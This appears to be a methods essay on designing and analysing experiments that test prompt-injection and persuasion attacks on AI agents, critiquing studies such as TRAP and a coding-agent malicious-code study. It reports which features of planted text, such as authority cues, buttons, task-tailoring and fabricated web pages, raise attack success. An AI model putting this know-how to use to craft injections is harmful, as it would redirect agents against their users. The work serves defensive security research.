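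Matched sets can't remove features that always accompany a style. But every possible confounder is in the text, so if a critic later suggests that the authority texts contained more commands, the team can count the commands and adjust for them, as long as some authority texts have few and some plain requests have many. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) propose having a language model generate the texts and using its internal representation of each one to adjust for features that nobody thought to list. This could help with a large set of machine-written attacks, but not when two features always occur together.

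### Blind checks of the intended style

The writer of a text meant to invoke authority is a bad judge of whether it does. Experimental psychologists usually guard against this with a manipulation check, in which other people report what they perceived. For planted texts, raters read them all in random order, without labels, and score each one from 0 to 10 on every style in the study. They also score its formality, its clarity and how reasonable the request seems.

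Scoring each style separately is better than asking raters to pick the main one, because a forced choice hides mixtures. Raters might correctly pick authority as the main style of a text that scores 8 on authority and 7 on urgency, but the text would still be useless for separating the two. Such mixtures are easy to write by accident. TRAP, for example, describes its authority notice on the calendar site as inducing urgency. The team should set the passing scores in advance and rewrite or drop any text that fails.

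A language model can do some of the rating if it isn't one of the models under test, but its reliability needs checking too. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on software projects containing malicious code and varied how the user phrased the request. To find realistic phrasings, they collected 635 usable requests from social media and had a model score each on 12 features, such as verbosity, ambiguity and emotional tone. The model scored a random 5% of the requests a second time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the two sets of scores was between 0.50 and 0.73 for 11 features. It was 0 for the twelfth, contradiction, probably because almost none of the requests contradicted themselves. The model was moderately consistent overall, but this check doesn't show whether its scores were correct.

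Zhu and colleagues then had another model rewrite the experiment's task instructions in the chosen styles. Their published checks on the rewrites cover things like length and missing content but not style, although the 12-feature scoring was ready to use. A style check was clearly needed, because for one style the model was told both to write a terse request that left out important information and to remove no information from the original, and it can't have fully done both.

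A persuasion style can be defined by the text or by what the reader perceives. Fong and Grimmer define a treatment by the text alone, so an authority text remains one even if a reader misses the cue. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) defines the treatment as what the reader perceives, and assumes for simplicity that this matches the researcher's label. That assumption is more natural when particular words define the treatment than when the treatment is something as diffuse as authority. The choice of definition affects how to interpret a null result. If authority texts do no better than plain requests, the agent may have recognised the authority and ignored it, or it may have missed the cue. Asking the tested model to score the texts for authority gives some evidence about which happened, but this needs a separate session because asking during the attack run would alert the agent.

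None of these checks should use attack results. Zhu and colleagues grouped their real requests into 15 styles, tested them all on a subset of the main benchmark, and kept the three whose attack results differed most from the baseline. This is a sensible way to find styles worth studying, but extreme pilot results are partly luck, and that luck will bias the main estimates if the analysis includes the pilot runs. *How to make causal inferences using texts* (2022) recommends splitting the sample, using one part to choose which features to study and the other to estimate their effects. In an agent experiment, that means choosing styles on one set of tasks and testing them on another.

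### Matched neutral texts

A bare request is a poor reference level if the persuasive texts are three times as long, because extra text can change an agent's behaviour whatever it contains. A neutral text of the same length should remove this difference. The experiment by Jeong and colleagues shows why this control is necessary and how it can go wrong.

Their agents worked on web research or coding tasks after a conversation about something else. In the first condition there was no earlier conversation. In the second, the agent received a neutral prompt matched to the persuasive one in length and number of turns. In the third, it received an argument against an opinion it had just stated, on a topic such as university tenure. For web research, the three conditions had 150, 150 and 750 runs, the last divided among five persuasion tactics. Nobody tried to hijack the agent, and the main model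 was GPT-4.1-nano, a small one from 2025, so the results don't measure vulnerability to attack. They do show what a control text can do:

| Average outcome | No earlier text | Neutral text | Persuasive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of web research | 83.1 s | 61.5 s | 95.9 s |
| Web domains visited | 2.47 | 2.08 | 2.42 |
| Coding time | 21.4 s | 51.0 s | 25.2 s |

The neutral text shortened web research by 21.7 seconds and more than doubled coding time, so the apparent effect of persuasion depends heavily on the comparison. Persuasion lengthened web research by 34.4 seconds (56%, the figure in the paper's abstract) compared with the neutral text, and by 12.7 seconds (15%) compared with no text. The abstract also reports a 16.3% increase in domains visited and faster coding, but both are true only in comparison with the neutral text. Compared with agents that had no earlier conversation,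 persuaded agents visited about as many domains and coded slightly more slowly.

Jeong and colleagues report all three conditions and defend the neutral text as the main comparison because it separates persuasion from the general effect of having a conversation first. The principle is right, but it works only if the two texts differ only in persuasion. In the paper's overview figure, the example neutral prompt is a request for a cookie recipe, and the persuasive one is an argument about climate geoengineering. The prompts therefore also differ in topic and in the kind of answer they call for, and either difference could affect what the agent does next.

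For planted attacks, a neutral text should make the same request as the persuasive versions, on the same subject, and fill the remaining space with plain facts, such as the book's page count and shelf number on the library site. The team should write several neutral texts, since different filler could have different effects, and should add some runs with only the request. If the request succeeds equally often with and without filler, the filler probably has little effect. If the success rates differ, comparing the persuasive texts with only one of these baselines will mislead readers.

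### What a location includes

Location is harder to vary on its own than it looks. Even if the words stay the same, moving a text changes who appears to have written it and how close it is to what the agent is looking for.

TRAP tested attacks in four locations on its LinkedIn clone while the agent tried to find out where a candidate was allowed to work. Attacks in the "About" section of the candidate's profile succeeded in more than half of the runs, while attacks in a random post in the feed succeeded in 4% or fewer. The paper's breakdown by model gives only 16% to 30% for the "About" section, so the exact rates are uncertain, but that section had the highest rate in five of the six rows. The answer to the task was also supposed to be there, so the result may mean that agents trust profile text or that they follow instructions wherever they expect the answer. A second task whose answer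 is in a post would help distinguish between these explanations.

The apparent author is harder to separate from the location. A notice on a library's front page seems to come from the library, so even a plain request carries some authority. Raters should score the texts twice, once in isolation and once on the page. If the plain request gains authority on the front page, the team can accept this as part of what that location means and report it. It can also narrow the difference between locations by having a named reader sign both the review and the notice.

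### Three meanings of task context

Task context can refer to what the user wants, how the user phrases it, or how closely the planted text fits it. Each can vary independently, so a study should treat them as separate attributes.

Fit is the one that an attacker controls. TRAP tested it by rewriting the planted texts for two user tasks, one on the calendar site and one on the food-delivery site. The rewrites changed at most 20% of each text, replacing general phrases with specifics of what the user wanted, such as the details of the event. Each version was tested on six models with 35 texts per site, giving 210 runs per site. Successful attacks rose from 7 to 39 on the calendar site (3.3% to 18.6%) and from 14 to 35 on the food-delivery site (6.7% to 16.7%). The effect varied a good deal between models. DeepSeek-R1's rate went from 8.6% to 42.9% on the calendar site but from 22.9% to 20.0%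 on the food-delivery site, and GPT-5's never rose above 5.7%.

These are large changes for such a light edit, but the choice of tasks is puzzling. The researchers call the two their most vulnerable prompts, yet the untailored rates of 3.3% and 6.7% are far below the benchmark's average of 25%, and the paper doesn't explain why. If the researchers picked tasks with unusually low rates, some increase would be likely on a second try even without tailoring. This probably explains little of the change, since repeated runs on a sample of 120 tasks differed by less than 3% in attack success rate. The bigger limitation is that tasks near zero have the most room to rise. The researchers warn against generalising from this small sample.

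The tailored texts were also more specific than the originals, which could help an attack by making it sound less like spam. A better control is a text that is equally specific but about the wrong task, such as one that mentions event details to an agent ordering pizza. If it works as well as the tailored text, fit to the task doesn't explain the tailored text's effect.

The user's phrasing is outside the attacker's control, but it may still affect the outcome. Zhu and colleagues crossed four task types with four phrasings and three sets of standing instructions for the agent, using 20 software projects and two ways of hiding the malicious code. The main experiment ran GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and produced 1,917 usable runs. The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of a successful attack (successes divided by failures) with those under the baseline phrasing, after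 adjusting for task type and standing instructions:

| User's phrasing | Attack success rate | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.8% | reference | |
| Chatty and vague | 21.1% | 0.74 | 0.54 to 1.01 |
| Terse, indirect and incomplete | 20.5% | 0.71 | 0.51 to 0.98 |
| Full of typos and vague | 26.5% | 1.04 | 0.76 to 1.41 |

Only the terse style has an interval that excludes 1, and it does so narrowly. Given three comparisons and styles chosen for their pilot results, this is weak evidence that terse requests lower the risk. The phrasings may also have differed less than intended. In the two task types that involved fixing an issue, the agent received the full text of the issue whatever the style, so only the surrounding words varied.

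Even if the effect is real, its cause is unclear because each style combines several features. A terse request, for example, is short, indirect and incomplete. Zhu and colleagues also give conflicting explanations. In one passage they suggest that an underspecified request makes the agent explore more thoroughly and discover the malicious files. In another they say that the agent does less, and describe a case in which it made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and never reached the malicious code. Their other results favour the second explanation. Agents given terse requests raised the alarm slightly less often than the baseline (10.6% against 12.7%) and completed fewer tasks (54.7% against 62.3%), so users would gain little from adopting that style.

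The user's task mattered much more. Attacks succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the task was to run the project's tests and in 8.6% when it was to fix a bug. The malicious code was in a test file in both cases, so its location can't explain the gap. When the task was to install the project, attacks succeeded in 24.9% of runs, but this comparison is less clean because the code was in a configuration file, so both the task and the location changed.

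### A worked set of levels

The earlier version of the library study varied the user's task, which also changed how well the planted text fitted that task. The new version makes fit the third attribute and uses both user tasks, recommending a novel and tidying a reading list, to balance the wording. Half of the planted texts mention recommending and half mention tidying, and each fits only the task it mentions. Each phrase is a match as often as a mismatch, so neither specificity nor any particular word can explain an effect of fit.

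The team writes six base texts, makes three style versions of each, and produces each version with two different task phrases, for a total of 36 texts. The request for a green star is identical in all of them. Each text appears once on the site as unformatted prose, signed by a named reader and within 5% of a common length. There are still 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 attack profiles, but each now has six wordings and occurs with both user tasks.

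| Attribute | Level | What it contains | What it leaves out | Check before the main runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion style | Plain request | The request and neutral facts about the book | Rank, rules, deadlines, reasons to comply | Blind raters give low scores on both authority and urgency |
| Persuasion style | Authority | The same request, with a claim that the head librarian wants it done | Deadlines, penalties, praise | High on authority, low on urgency, and as clear as the plain version |
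| Persuasion style | Urgency | The same request, with a time limit | Rank, rules, penalties | High on urgency, low on authority, and as clear as the plain version |
| Location | Reader's review | The text as the middle one of five reviews | Other planted texts, extra copies | Both user tasks take the agent through the page; raters score the style again in place |
| Location | Front-page notice | The same text as the middle one of five notices | Library logo, special formatting | As for the review |
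| Task context | Matching | A phrase naming the user's current task | Any mention of the other task | Raters who see the user's request judge the text relevant to it |
| Task context | Mismatched | An equally specific phrase naming the other task | Any mention of the current task | Raters judge it less relevant but equally specific |

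## Assigning feature combinations so that effects can be separated

The library study now has 12 attack profiles, six wordings of each and two user tasks, which makes 144 different runs. The team can run all of them, a subset chosen by formula, or a random sample. This choice determines which effects the team can tell apart.

### Four ways to choose the runs

A larger study might have seven attributes with two levels each and a budget of 1,280 runs. A full factorial design runs each of the 128 combinations ten times. A fractional factorial runs only some of the combinations, chosen by a formula that keeps the attributes balanced against one another. With independent random draws, as in a conjoint experiment, software picks each attribute's level at random for every run. A one-factor-at-a-time plan uses a baseline attack and seven variants, each of which changes one attribute.

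| Plan | Combinations | Runs compared for each effect | What the team can separate | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full factorial | 128 | 640 with 640 | All main effects and all interactions | Somebody has to build all 128 |
| Fractional factorial | 16 | 640 with 640 | Main effects from one another and from two-way interactions, but not all two-way interactions from one another | Relies on larger interactions being small |
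| Independent random draws | In practice all 128, about ten runs each | About 640 with 640 | All main effects and two-way interactions | Some imbalance by chance |
| One factor at a time | 8 | 160 with 160 | Each attribute's effect at the baseline | No information on interactions |

A main effect is an attribute's AMCE with equal weight on every combination.

Changing one attribute at a time needs only eight combinations, but it takes four times as many runs as the other three plans to reach the same precision. In those plans, every run counts towards every effect. Here, a run with a changed location, for example, counts only towards the effect of location. All seven comparisons also share one baseline group, so if the baseline attack happens to fail unusually often, all seven changes appear to strengthen it. The plan still suits narrow questions about one particular baseline, such as when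 a company knows of one working attack on its product and wants to know which part to block first.

For most other agent studies, the choice is between a full factorial and random draws. A full factorial guarantees balance and is the better choice when there are at most a few hundred combinations, as in the library study. Random draws scale better as attributes are added. An eighth attribute doubles the full factorial to 256 combinations, but a team using random draws can keep its 1,280 runs and still estimate every main effect about as precisely as before.

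The draws don't have to give every level the same chance. In their experiment on presidential candidates, Bansak and colleagues made straight candidates four times as likely as gay ones, to resemble the politicians expected to run. The attributes stay independent as long as software draws each one separately, but unequal chances change the mixture over which the effects are averaged and leave fewer runs for the rare levels.

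Fractional factorials made more sense when combinations were harder to produce. Bansak and colleagues recount that before computer-administered surveys, respondents often judged dozens of profiles printed on paper, and researchers made strict assumptions about which attributes could interact. Marketing researchers still often use such designs. A team testing agents has little reason to accept those assumptions if it assembles its texts with software, but a team that builds every test page by hand might have reason to.

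### How a half-fraction can mislead

The smallest case shows what can go wrong. Reduce the library study to three attributes with two levels each: style, location and fit. Code the levels as −1 and +1. The full factorial has eight combinations. A half-fraction has four, and the usual recipe sets the third attribute equal to the product of the first two:

| Style | Location | Style × location | Fit | Success rate (invented) |
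|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (−1) | Review (−1) | +1 | Matching (+1) | 35% |
| Authority (+1) | Review (−1) | −1 | Mismatched (−1) | 15% |
| Plain (−1) | Front page (+1) | −1 | Mismatched (−1) | 15% |
| Authority (+1) | Front page (+1) | +1 | Matching (+1) | 35% |

In this example, authority is convincing in a front-page notice but suspicious in a stranger's review, and the reverse is true of a plain request. Changing the level of fit would not change any of the success rates.

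The only real effect is the interaction between style and location. Authority and plain requests both succeed 25% of the time on average, as do reviews and notices. But texts that match the user's task succeed 35% of the time and mismatched ones 15%, so the team would wrongly conclude that fit raises the success rate by 20 points, and might tell developers to watch for planted text that mentions the user's task.

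More runs of the same four combinations wouldn't separate the effect of fit from the style × location interaction. Their columns are identical, so the data contain only the sum of the two effects. This is called aliasing, and it affects all three attributes. If style, location and fit are A, B and C, then C = A × B. Multiplying both sides by A gives A × C = B, because A × A is always 1. The effect of location is therefore aliased with the interaction between style and fit. By the same argument, the effect of style is aliased with the interaction between location and fit.

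Aliasing can also hide a real effect. Suppose matching texts succeeded 20 percentage points more often, and the interaction between style and location was equally large but in the opposite direction. All four combinations would then succeed 25% of the time, and the team would find no effect.

A team can fix this by running the other four combinations, in which fit is the opposite of the product. With the success rates in the table, matching texts in these combinations succeed 15% of the time and mismatched ones 35%, an apparent effect of −20 points. Averaging +20 and −20 gives the true effect of fit, which is zero. Half the difference between them gives the interaction, which is 20 points. A team can start with four combinations and add the other four if the result looks important, provided that the model hasn't changed in between.

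Half-fractions are much safer with more attributes. With five attributes, the team can set the fifth to the product of the other four and run 16 combinations instead of 32. Each main effect is then aliased only with a four-way interaction, and each two-way interaction only with a three-way one. Experimenters in other fields usually expect such high-order interactions to be small, but this is still an assumption for AI agents.

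### Blocking and pairing by task

User tasks can differ so much in vulnerability that a chance imbalance in how they are assigned looks like an effect of attack style. Suppose attacks succeed 45% of the time on one task and 9% on another, roughly the gap that Zhu and colleagues found between running a project's tests and fixing a bug. A team makes 50 runs with the authority style and 50 with a plain request. By chance, 28 of the authority runs and 22 of the plain ones use the more vulnerable task. Even if style has no effect, authority will succeed about 29% of the time and plain requests about 25%.

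Blocking keeps differences between tasks from being mistaken for effects of style. The team treats each task as a block, gives every style the same number of runs in each block, and compares the styles within blocks. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* did this by running all of its persuasion principles on every user task. Base texts and models can also serve as blocks. The runs within each block should go in random order.

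A matched pair is the smallest possible block, with two runs that differ in a single attribute. The library study contains many such pairs, for example the authority and plain versions of one base text, in the same location and for the same user task. Pairing helps most when success varies widely from one text or task to another, because comparing within pairs removes that variation. The team should save the outcomes pair by pair, because totals alone don't show how often one version succeeded where the other failed.

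Blocking keeps differences between blocks out of a comparison only if the attribute being compared varies within the blocks. If every run on one task uses a button and every run on another uses a link, comparing buttons with links also means comparing the two tasks.

### Dependence built into the plan

TRAP may have this problem with buttons and links, and it does have it with location. In the main data, each website had only one location for the planted text, so any effect of location can't be separated from the effect of the site. Only the experiment on the LinkedIn clone varied location within a site.

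The paper says that the researchers alternated between buttons and links, assigning one form to each "task suite", but it doesn't give the order or define the term. If a task suite is a website with its three tasks, three sites had only buttons and three had only links. If it is a single user task, both forms could appear on the same site but never on the same task. One table caption lists 35 task suites per model for a single user task, which suggests that a suite is one pairing of a task and a text. In that case, both forms could appear on every task.

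The paper's published examples are most consistent with a fixed form for each site, with links on the calendar site and buttons on the email, food-delivery and LinkedIn clones, but there are too few to be sure. The code or the run logs would settle the question, but according to the appendix, the code will not be released until after the paper is accepted.

Of the 948 successful attacks, 735 used buttons and 213 used links. If each form had half of the 3,780 runs, attacks with buttons succeeded 38.9% of the time and attacks with links 11.3%. Korgul, Yang and colleagues describe buttons as over 3.5 times more effective on the project page, *Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, and suggest that models associate buttons with mandatory steps.

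The pooled counts can't establish this if each site had its own form. In a side experiment on the calendar site, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 9 of 104 runs (9%), compared with 30% of its runs across all six sites. The low rate may mean that links are weak, or that the agent had trouble with the calendar itself and often missed the planted text. It completed the user's task in only 13 of those runs, which is consistent with the second explanation.

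The controlled email test described earlier, with 35 pairs of button and link texts under one user task, is much better evidence:

| Model | Buttons' share of successes, main data | Success rate with a button, email test | Success rate with a link, email test | Buttons' share of successes, email test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.8% | 46% | 6% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 66% | 9% | 88% |
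| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 88.3% | 46% | 6% | 89% |

The last column is calculated from the published percentages, which correspond to 16 successes against 2, 23 against 3, and 16 against 2 among 35 pairs. Neither the site nor the task can explain such gaps, and chance is unlikely to. Even if both of Claude's link successes came from pairs in which the button failed, the button alone would have succeeded in 16 pairs and the link alone in 2.

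Buttons therefore did work far better than links on this email task. The average gap was about 46 points, compared with 28 in the pooled data, so the pooled figure may understate the effect. But the test covered one user task and three models from 2025, and the average gap over all six sites remains unknown. The explanation about mandatory steps is plausible but untested, since the experiment didn't vary whether the button looked mandatory.

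Choosing the form by coin flip for each of the 3,780 runs would have been better and required no extra runs. Both forms would then have appeared on every task, and the pooled comparison would have been a fair average over the six sites.

### Combinations that cannot exist

Drawing each feature independently can produce profiles that no real page could display. TRAP's framework can overwrite any text on its cloned websites, and it puts a working link in the address field of a calendar event. A site that shows reviews as plain text can't display a working button in a review. If the team tests that combination anyway, the average effects it estimates will include an attack that nobody could carry out on the real site.

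Restricted randomisation excludes such combinations from the draw. Bansak and colleagues consider this compatible with valid causal inference unless researchers take it to extremes, but they warn that it requires care in estimating and interpreting the effects. An invented example shows why. The library team adds a new attribute, whether the attacker's request is written out or presented as a button. Reviews are plain text, which leaves three possible combinations, and the team runs each one 100 times:

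| Location | Written request | Button |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's review | 30% | impossible |
| Front-page notice | 10% | 20% |

Among front-page notices, buttons succeed 20% of the time and written requests 10%, so the button raises the success rate by 10 points. Averaged over all 200 of their runs, however, written requests also succeed 20% of the time, and the button appears to have no effect. This is because half of those runs put the request in a review, where attacks work better and buttons can't exist.

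The AMCE should therefore average only over settings in which both levels are possible. In its formula, the weight w(b) must be zero for any combination b of the other attributes that rules out either level. The same applies to the effect of location. Comparing all reviews with all notices gives a gap of 15 points, but only written requests appear in both locations, and for those the gap is 20 points.

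Each effect now covers a different set of attacks, and the team should report which set that is. The 10 points apply to front-page notices and the 20 points to written requests. Alternatively, the team can merge location and form into one attribute with three levels (written review, written notice and notice with a button) and compare any two levels directly.

Teams should be slower to exclude combinations that are merely odd. Survey researchers worry that an implausible candidate will confuse respondents, but an attacker can use any combination the site allows. Odd combinations may work, so it is better to give them a low weight in the average than to leave them out.

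### Features recorded after the fact

Researchers sometimes assign a few attributes and then analyse others that they only measured. The evidence for the measured attributes is much weaker, even though the results can look as if they all came from the same experiment.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied how the instructions given to an attacker affect its success in getting harmful answers from chat models. This isn't prompt injection, but the design problem is the same. The researchers took five real sets of instructions for human testers and had a language model rewrite each one for every combination of three types of harm and three degrees of specificity. An attacker model produced 100 prompts from each of the 45 resulting sets, and the researchers tried every prompt on five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave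 a usable result.

Feffer and colleagues used every template with every type of harm and degree of specificity, so differences between templates can't explain the effect of specificity. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instruction named a broad type of harm, 16.1% when it named a subtype, and 17.3% when it added a specific example of that subtype. Because the design crossed specificity with type of harm, they could see that the rise from 16.1% to 17.3% came entirely from psychological harm.

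They measured three other properties without assigning them: the instruction's length, whether it gave examples, and whether it defined harm. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time with examples and 14.4% without. With definitions the rate was 15.1%, and without them it was 18.7%. But examples and definitions came with the template and were the same in all nine of its versions:

| Source of the template | Examples | Definitions of harm | Words in the original |
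|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | no | 169 |
| UK AI Security Institute | yes | yes | 373 |
| Meta | no | yes | 138 |
| KAIST, a Korean university | no | no | 73 |
| Gray Swan, a security company | no | no | 159 |

The apparent effect of examples comes from comparing two templates with three others, so any other difference between the two groups could explain it. For instance, Gray Swan's template has no examples, but it is also written for professionals who test computer systems, while Anthropic's is written for ordinary people who are asked to provoke a chatbot. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their evidence is observational and that other features of the templates may explain it.

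Their statistical model includes a term for the template, meant to absorb such differences. With this term included, examples and definitions remained significant in the main analysis (p < 0.001 and p = 0.042) but were not significant in a replication with a stronger attacker model and 15,807 usable results (p = 0.083 and p = 0.182). Feffer and colleagues then dropped the template term because it was collinear with the two properties, meaning it overlapped with them too much for the model to separate their effects. Both p-values fell below 0.001, and they take this as confirmation of the main result.

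That conclusion is too strong. Dropping the term makes the model treat thousands of attempts as independent evidence about examples and definitions, although they came from only five templates. Clark criticised a similar error in experiments on words. The term was also more necessary in the replication, where the unexplained variance between templates was about ten times as large as in the main analysis. The inconclusive result from the model with the term is therefore more credible. Specificity, which the researchers did assign, was significant with or without the term.

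The researchers could also have assigned the other two properties, examples and definitions, with little extra work. Writing each template with both, either one, or neither would give 180 instructions instead of 45. With 25 prompts from each instruction instead of 100, the experiment would still have 22,500 attempts.

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an early study that estimated AMCEs for language models, depended even more heavily on measured features. It collected 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers and asked people and models for yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a harmful act was morally permissible. Each story had labels for features like whether the harm was avoidable. The study estimated AMCEs in the usual way, as differences between average answers.

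That works if the features vary independently across stories, but nobody had assigned them that way. Nie and colleagues argued that they should be random because the source papers investigated different theories, though they admitted that their selection of stories could bias the estimates. Their argument isn't convincing, because psychologists choose the features of their stories deliberately and all 62 moral stories came from four papers. A feature that is common in one paper will occur together with other features common in that paper, such as the kind of dilemma it uses most.

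*MoCa*'s comparisons between people and models are more reliable because both judged the same stories. If avoidable harm seems to matter more to people than to a model, the two did respond differently to those stories, even if another feature was the reason.

### Checking for dependence

A team can find most of these problems by examining its list of planned runs before running any of them. The simplest check is to cross-tabulate every attribute against every other one, and against user task, website, base text and model, counting the runs for each pair of levels. Empty cells and lopsided rows warn that effects may be hard to separate. For example, a table of form by website and task would show whether TRAP's pooled comparison of buttons and links is fair.

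Pairwise tables don't reveal every kind of aliasing. In the half-fraction, each pair of levels occurs once, so all three tables are balanced. The team can see the aliasing only by tabulating style, location and fit together, which shows that four of the eight cells are empty.

The rank of the design matrix is a more general check. This matrix has a row for each run, a column of ones for the baseline, and a column for each effect in the statistical model. Its rank is the number of columns that remain after removing any that the team could calculate by adding or subtracting multiples of the others. If the rank is lower than the number of columns, the data can't separate all the effects:

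| Design and effects in the model | Columns | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Half-fraction: three main effects and style × location | 5 | 4 |
| TRAP's main data, if each site had one form: site and form | 7 | 6 |
| Red-teaming instructions: template, examples and definitions | 7 | 5 |
| Library study, all 144 runs: style, location, fit, base text and user task | 11 | 11 |

Software doesn't always warn when the rank is too low. Ordinary regression programs usually drop a column and report it. The model in the red-teaming study instead treats the templates as random draws from a larger population, so it can produce estimates for examples and definitions even though the templates determine both completely.

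Partial dependence leaves the rank intact but makes the estimates less precise. The variance inflation factor measures this loss for each column of the matrix. It equals 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of that column's variation that the other columns predict. In the earlier example, 80% of authority texts were on the front page and 80% of plain requests were in reviews. The correlation between style and location is therefore 0.6, so R² is 0.36 and the factor is about 1.6. The team needs roughly 1.6 times as many runs to estimate the effect of authority as precisely as with a balanced plan. If the split is 95 to 5, the factor is 5.3.

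The thresholds of 5 or 10 that textbooks often give for the variance inflation factor are meant for observational data. With independent random draws and a few hundred runs, the factor should be very close to 1, and a value of 1.5 probably means there is a mistake in the assignment program or a forgotten restriction. The factor covers only the effects included in the matrix, so for the half-fraction it is exactly 1 for all three attributes if the team leaves out the interactions.

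After the experiment, the team should repeat the checks on the runs it analyses. Feffer and colleagues lost 1,688 attempts, 7.5% of the total, to response failures. If such failures are concentrated in a few feature combinations, the data can be unbalanced even though the plan was balanced.

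## Estimating main effects and setting the sample size

Suppose the library team expands its study to four persuasion styles (plain request, authority, urgency and social proof), three locations (reviews, front-page notices and event listings) and two task contexts (matching and mismatched). It runs each of the 24 attack profiles 100 times, for a total of 2,400 runs. The baseline attack success rate is 20%. Even with 600 runs per style, the team will detect a 10-point effect less than half the time if each style has only five wordings.

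### Differences in means and regression

If 150 of the 600 authority runs succeed and 120 of the 600 plain ones, the estimated AMCE of authority is the difference in success rates, 25% − 20% = 5 points. A linear regression gives the same answer:

Y = b₀ + b₁ × authority + b₂ × urgency + b₃ × social proof + b₄ × front page + b₅ × event listing + b₆ × mismatched

Y is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. Each variable on the right is 1 for runs with the level it represents and 0 for other runs. The reference levels (plain request, review and matching) have no variable, so b₁ is the effect of authority compared with a plain request. In a balanced plan like this one, b₁ equals the difference in means. If software drew the levels at random, the regression corrects for chance imbalances, such as slightly too many authority texts in reviews.

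The team needs weights if it assigned levels with unequal probabilities but wants the average over a different mixture. Suppose it put 80% of the texts in reviews and 20% in front-page notices, whatever their style, and wants both locations to count equally. Each run's weight is its location's desired share divided by its actual share, which is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for reviews and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for notices. With the invented success probabilities used earlier to introduce the AMCE, weighting changes the estimated effect of authority from 11 points to 5. Weighting also reduces precision, so 1,000 weighted runs here give about as much precision as 640 evenly split ones.

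The R package cjoint estimates AMCEs from conjoint data. According to its manual, *Package {cjoint}*, it assumes by default that attribute levels were assigned with equal probability and that no combinations were forbidden, so a team with any other design has to specify it before estimating.

### Percentage points and odds ratios

Many studies use logistic regression instead, which models the log odds of success and usually reports odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means an increase from 20% to 33% if the baseline success rate is 20%, but only from 2% to 3.9% if it is 2%. A security team wants to know how many more attacks will get through, which can't be calculated from an odds ratio without the baseline rate.

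Feffer and colleagues give this caveat about their own study of red-teaming instructions. They estimate that a typical difference between target models multiplies the odds of a successful attack by about 1.31. That would raise the success rate by 4.7 percentage points from a baseline of 20% and by 0.6 points from a baseline of 2%.

Odds ratios can also change when an analyst adds variables to the model, even if the experiment was balanced. In the coding-agent study by Zhu and colleagues, the success rates for terse and baseline requests (20.5% and 25.8%) give an odds ratio of 0.74, but the published, adjusted figure is 0.71. There was almost no imbalance to adjust for, because every phrasing occurred about equally often with every task. The ratios differ because 0.71 compares runs on the same kind of task, while 0.74 compares success rates averaged over all tasks, and an odds ratio calculated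 from averaged rates generally doesn't equal the average of the odds ratios for each kind of task.

The same adjustment would barely change the 5.3-percentage-point difference, but it makes the estimate slightly more precise by removing variation between tasks. Calculated from the published rates, the standard error falls from about 2.7 to 2.6 points.

A team can also use logistic regression and still report effects in percentage points. The team would use the fitted model to predict each run's success probability twice, once with authority and once with a plain request, and then average the differences.

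### Levels that never succeed

A level with no successes is a more serious problem for logistic regression. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, published 56 fabricated web pages on subjects with little or no existing web coverage. They asked three AI search tools about each page's subject in three tones, for 504 responses. The attack succeeded if the response included the page's content or a link to the page. By calculation from their tables, pages on a long-established domain succeeded in 101 of 180 responses (56%), and pages on new domains that the researchers submitted to Google succeeded in 55 of 189 (29%). Pages on new domains that they left for search engines to discover succeeded in 0 of 135.

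If an event never happens at one level of a feature, its odds there are zero. Zero has no finite logarithm, so ordinary logistic regression has no finite estimate for that level, and the software typically prints a warning or a huge coefficient with a huge standard error. Guerra and colleagues used a Bayesian model, whose prior keeps coefficients finite by treating extreme values as unlikely. It gave an odds ratio of 0.02 for the unsubmitted pages, but that number partly reflects the prior. The odds ratio of 17.5 for the established domain does too, because the model compares each level with the average of all three. Comparing 56% with 0% directly avoids this dependence on the prior.

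A difference in means also has a problem here, because the usual formula gives an observed success rate of 0% a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were certain. A better guide is the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate, which is about 3/n when none of n independent runs succeeds. In one of Zhu and colleagues' conditions (a chatty request to fix a bug, with no standing instructions), 0 of 40 attacks succeeded, so the limit is about 7%. For the unsubmitted pages, the limit would be about 2% if the 135 responses were independent. But they came from only 15 pages, and if responses about the same page usually turn out the same way, the limit is closer to 20%.

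### Runs that share a wording

The same problem affects the library study, where many runs share a wording. If all the runs were independent, the standard error would be easy to calculate. A run with a 20% chance of success has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the average of 600 such runs has a variance of 0.16 / 600. The difference between two styles has twice that variance, so its standard error is

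√(2 × 0.16 / 600) = 0.023, or 2.3 points.

But some wordings work better than others, so runs with the same wording tend to have similar outcomes. The intra-wording correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. At a baseline success rate of 20%, even a ρ of 0.05 means that the wordings' true success rates have a standard deviation of about 9 points. Many wordings would succeed about 11% or 29% of the time for reasons unrelated to persuasion style.

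With m runs per wording, each run is correlated with m − 1 others, and the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each style has five wordings, m is 120 and the design effect is 1 + 119 × 0.05 = 6.95. The standard error is then 2.3 × √6.95 = 6.1 points, and the 600 runs of a style give about as much precision as 86 independent runs. A team that used 2.3 points as the standard error would find a statistically significant difference between two equally effective styles about 46% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

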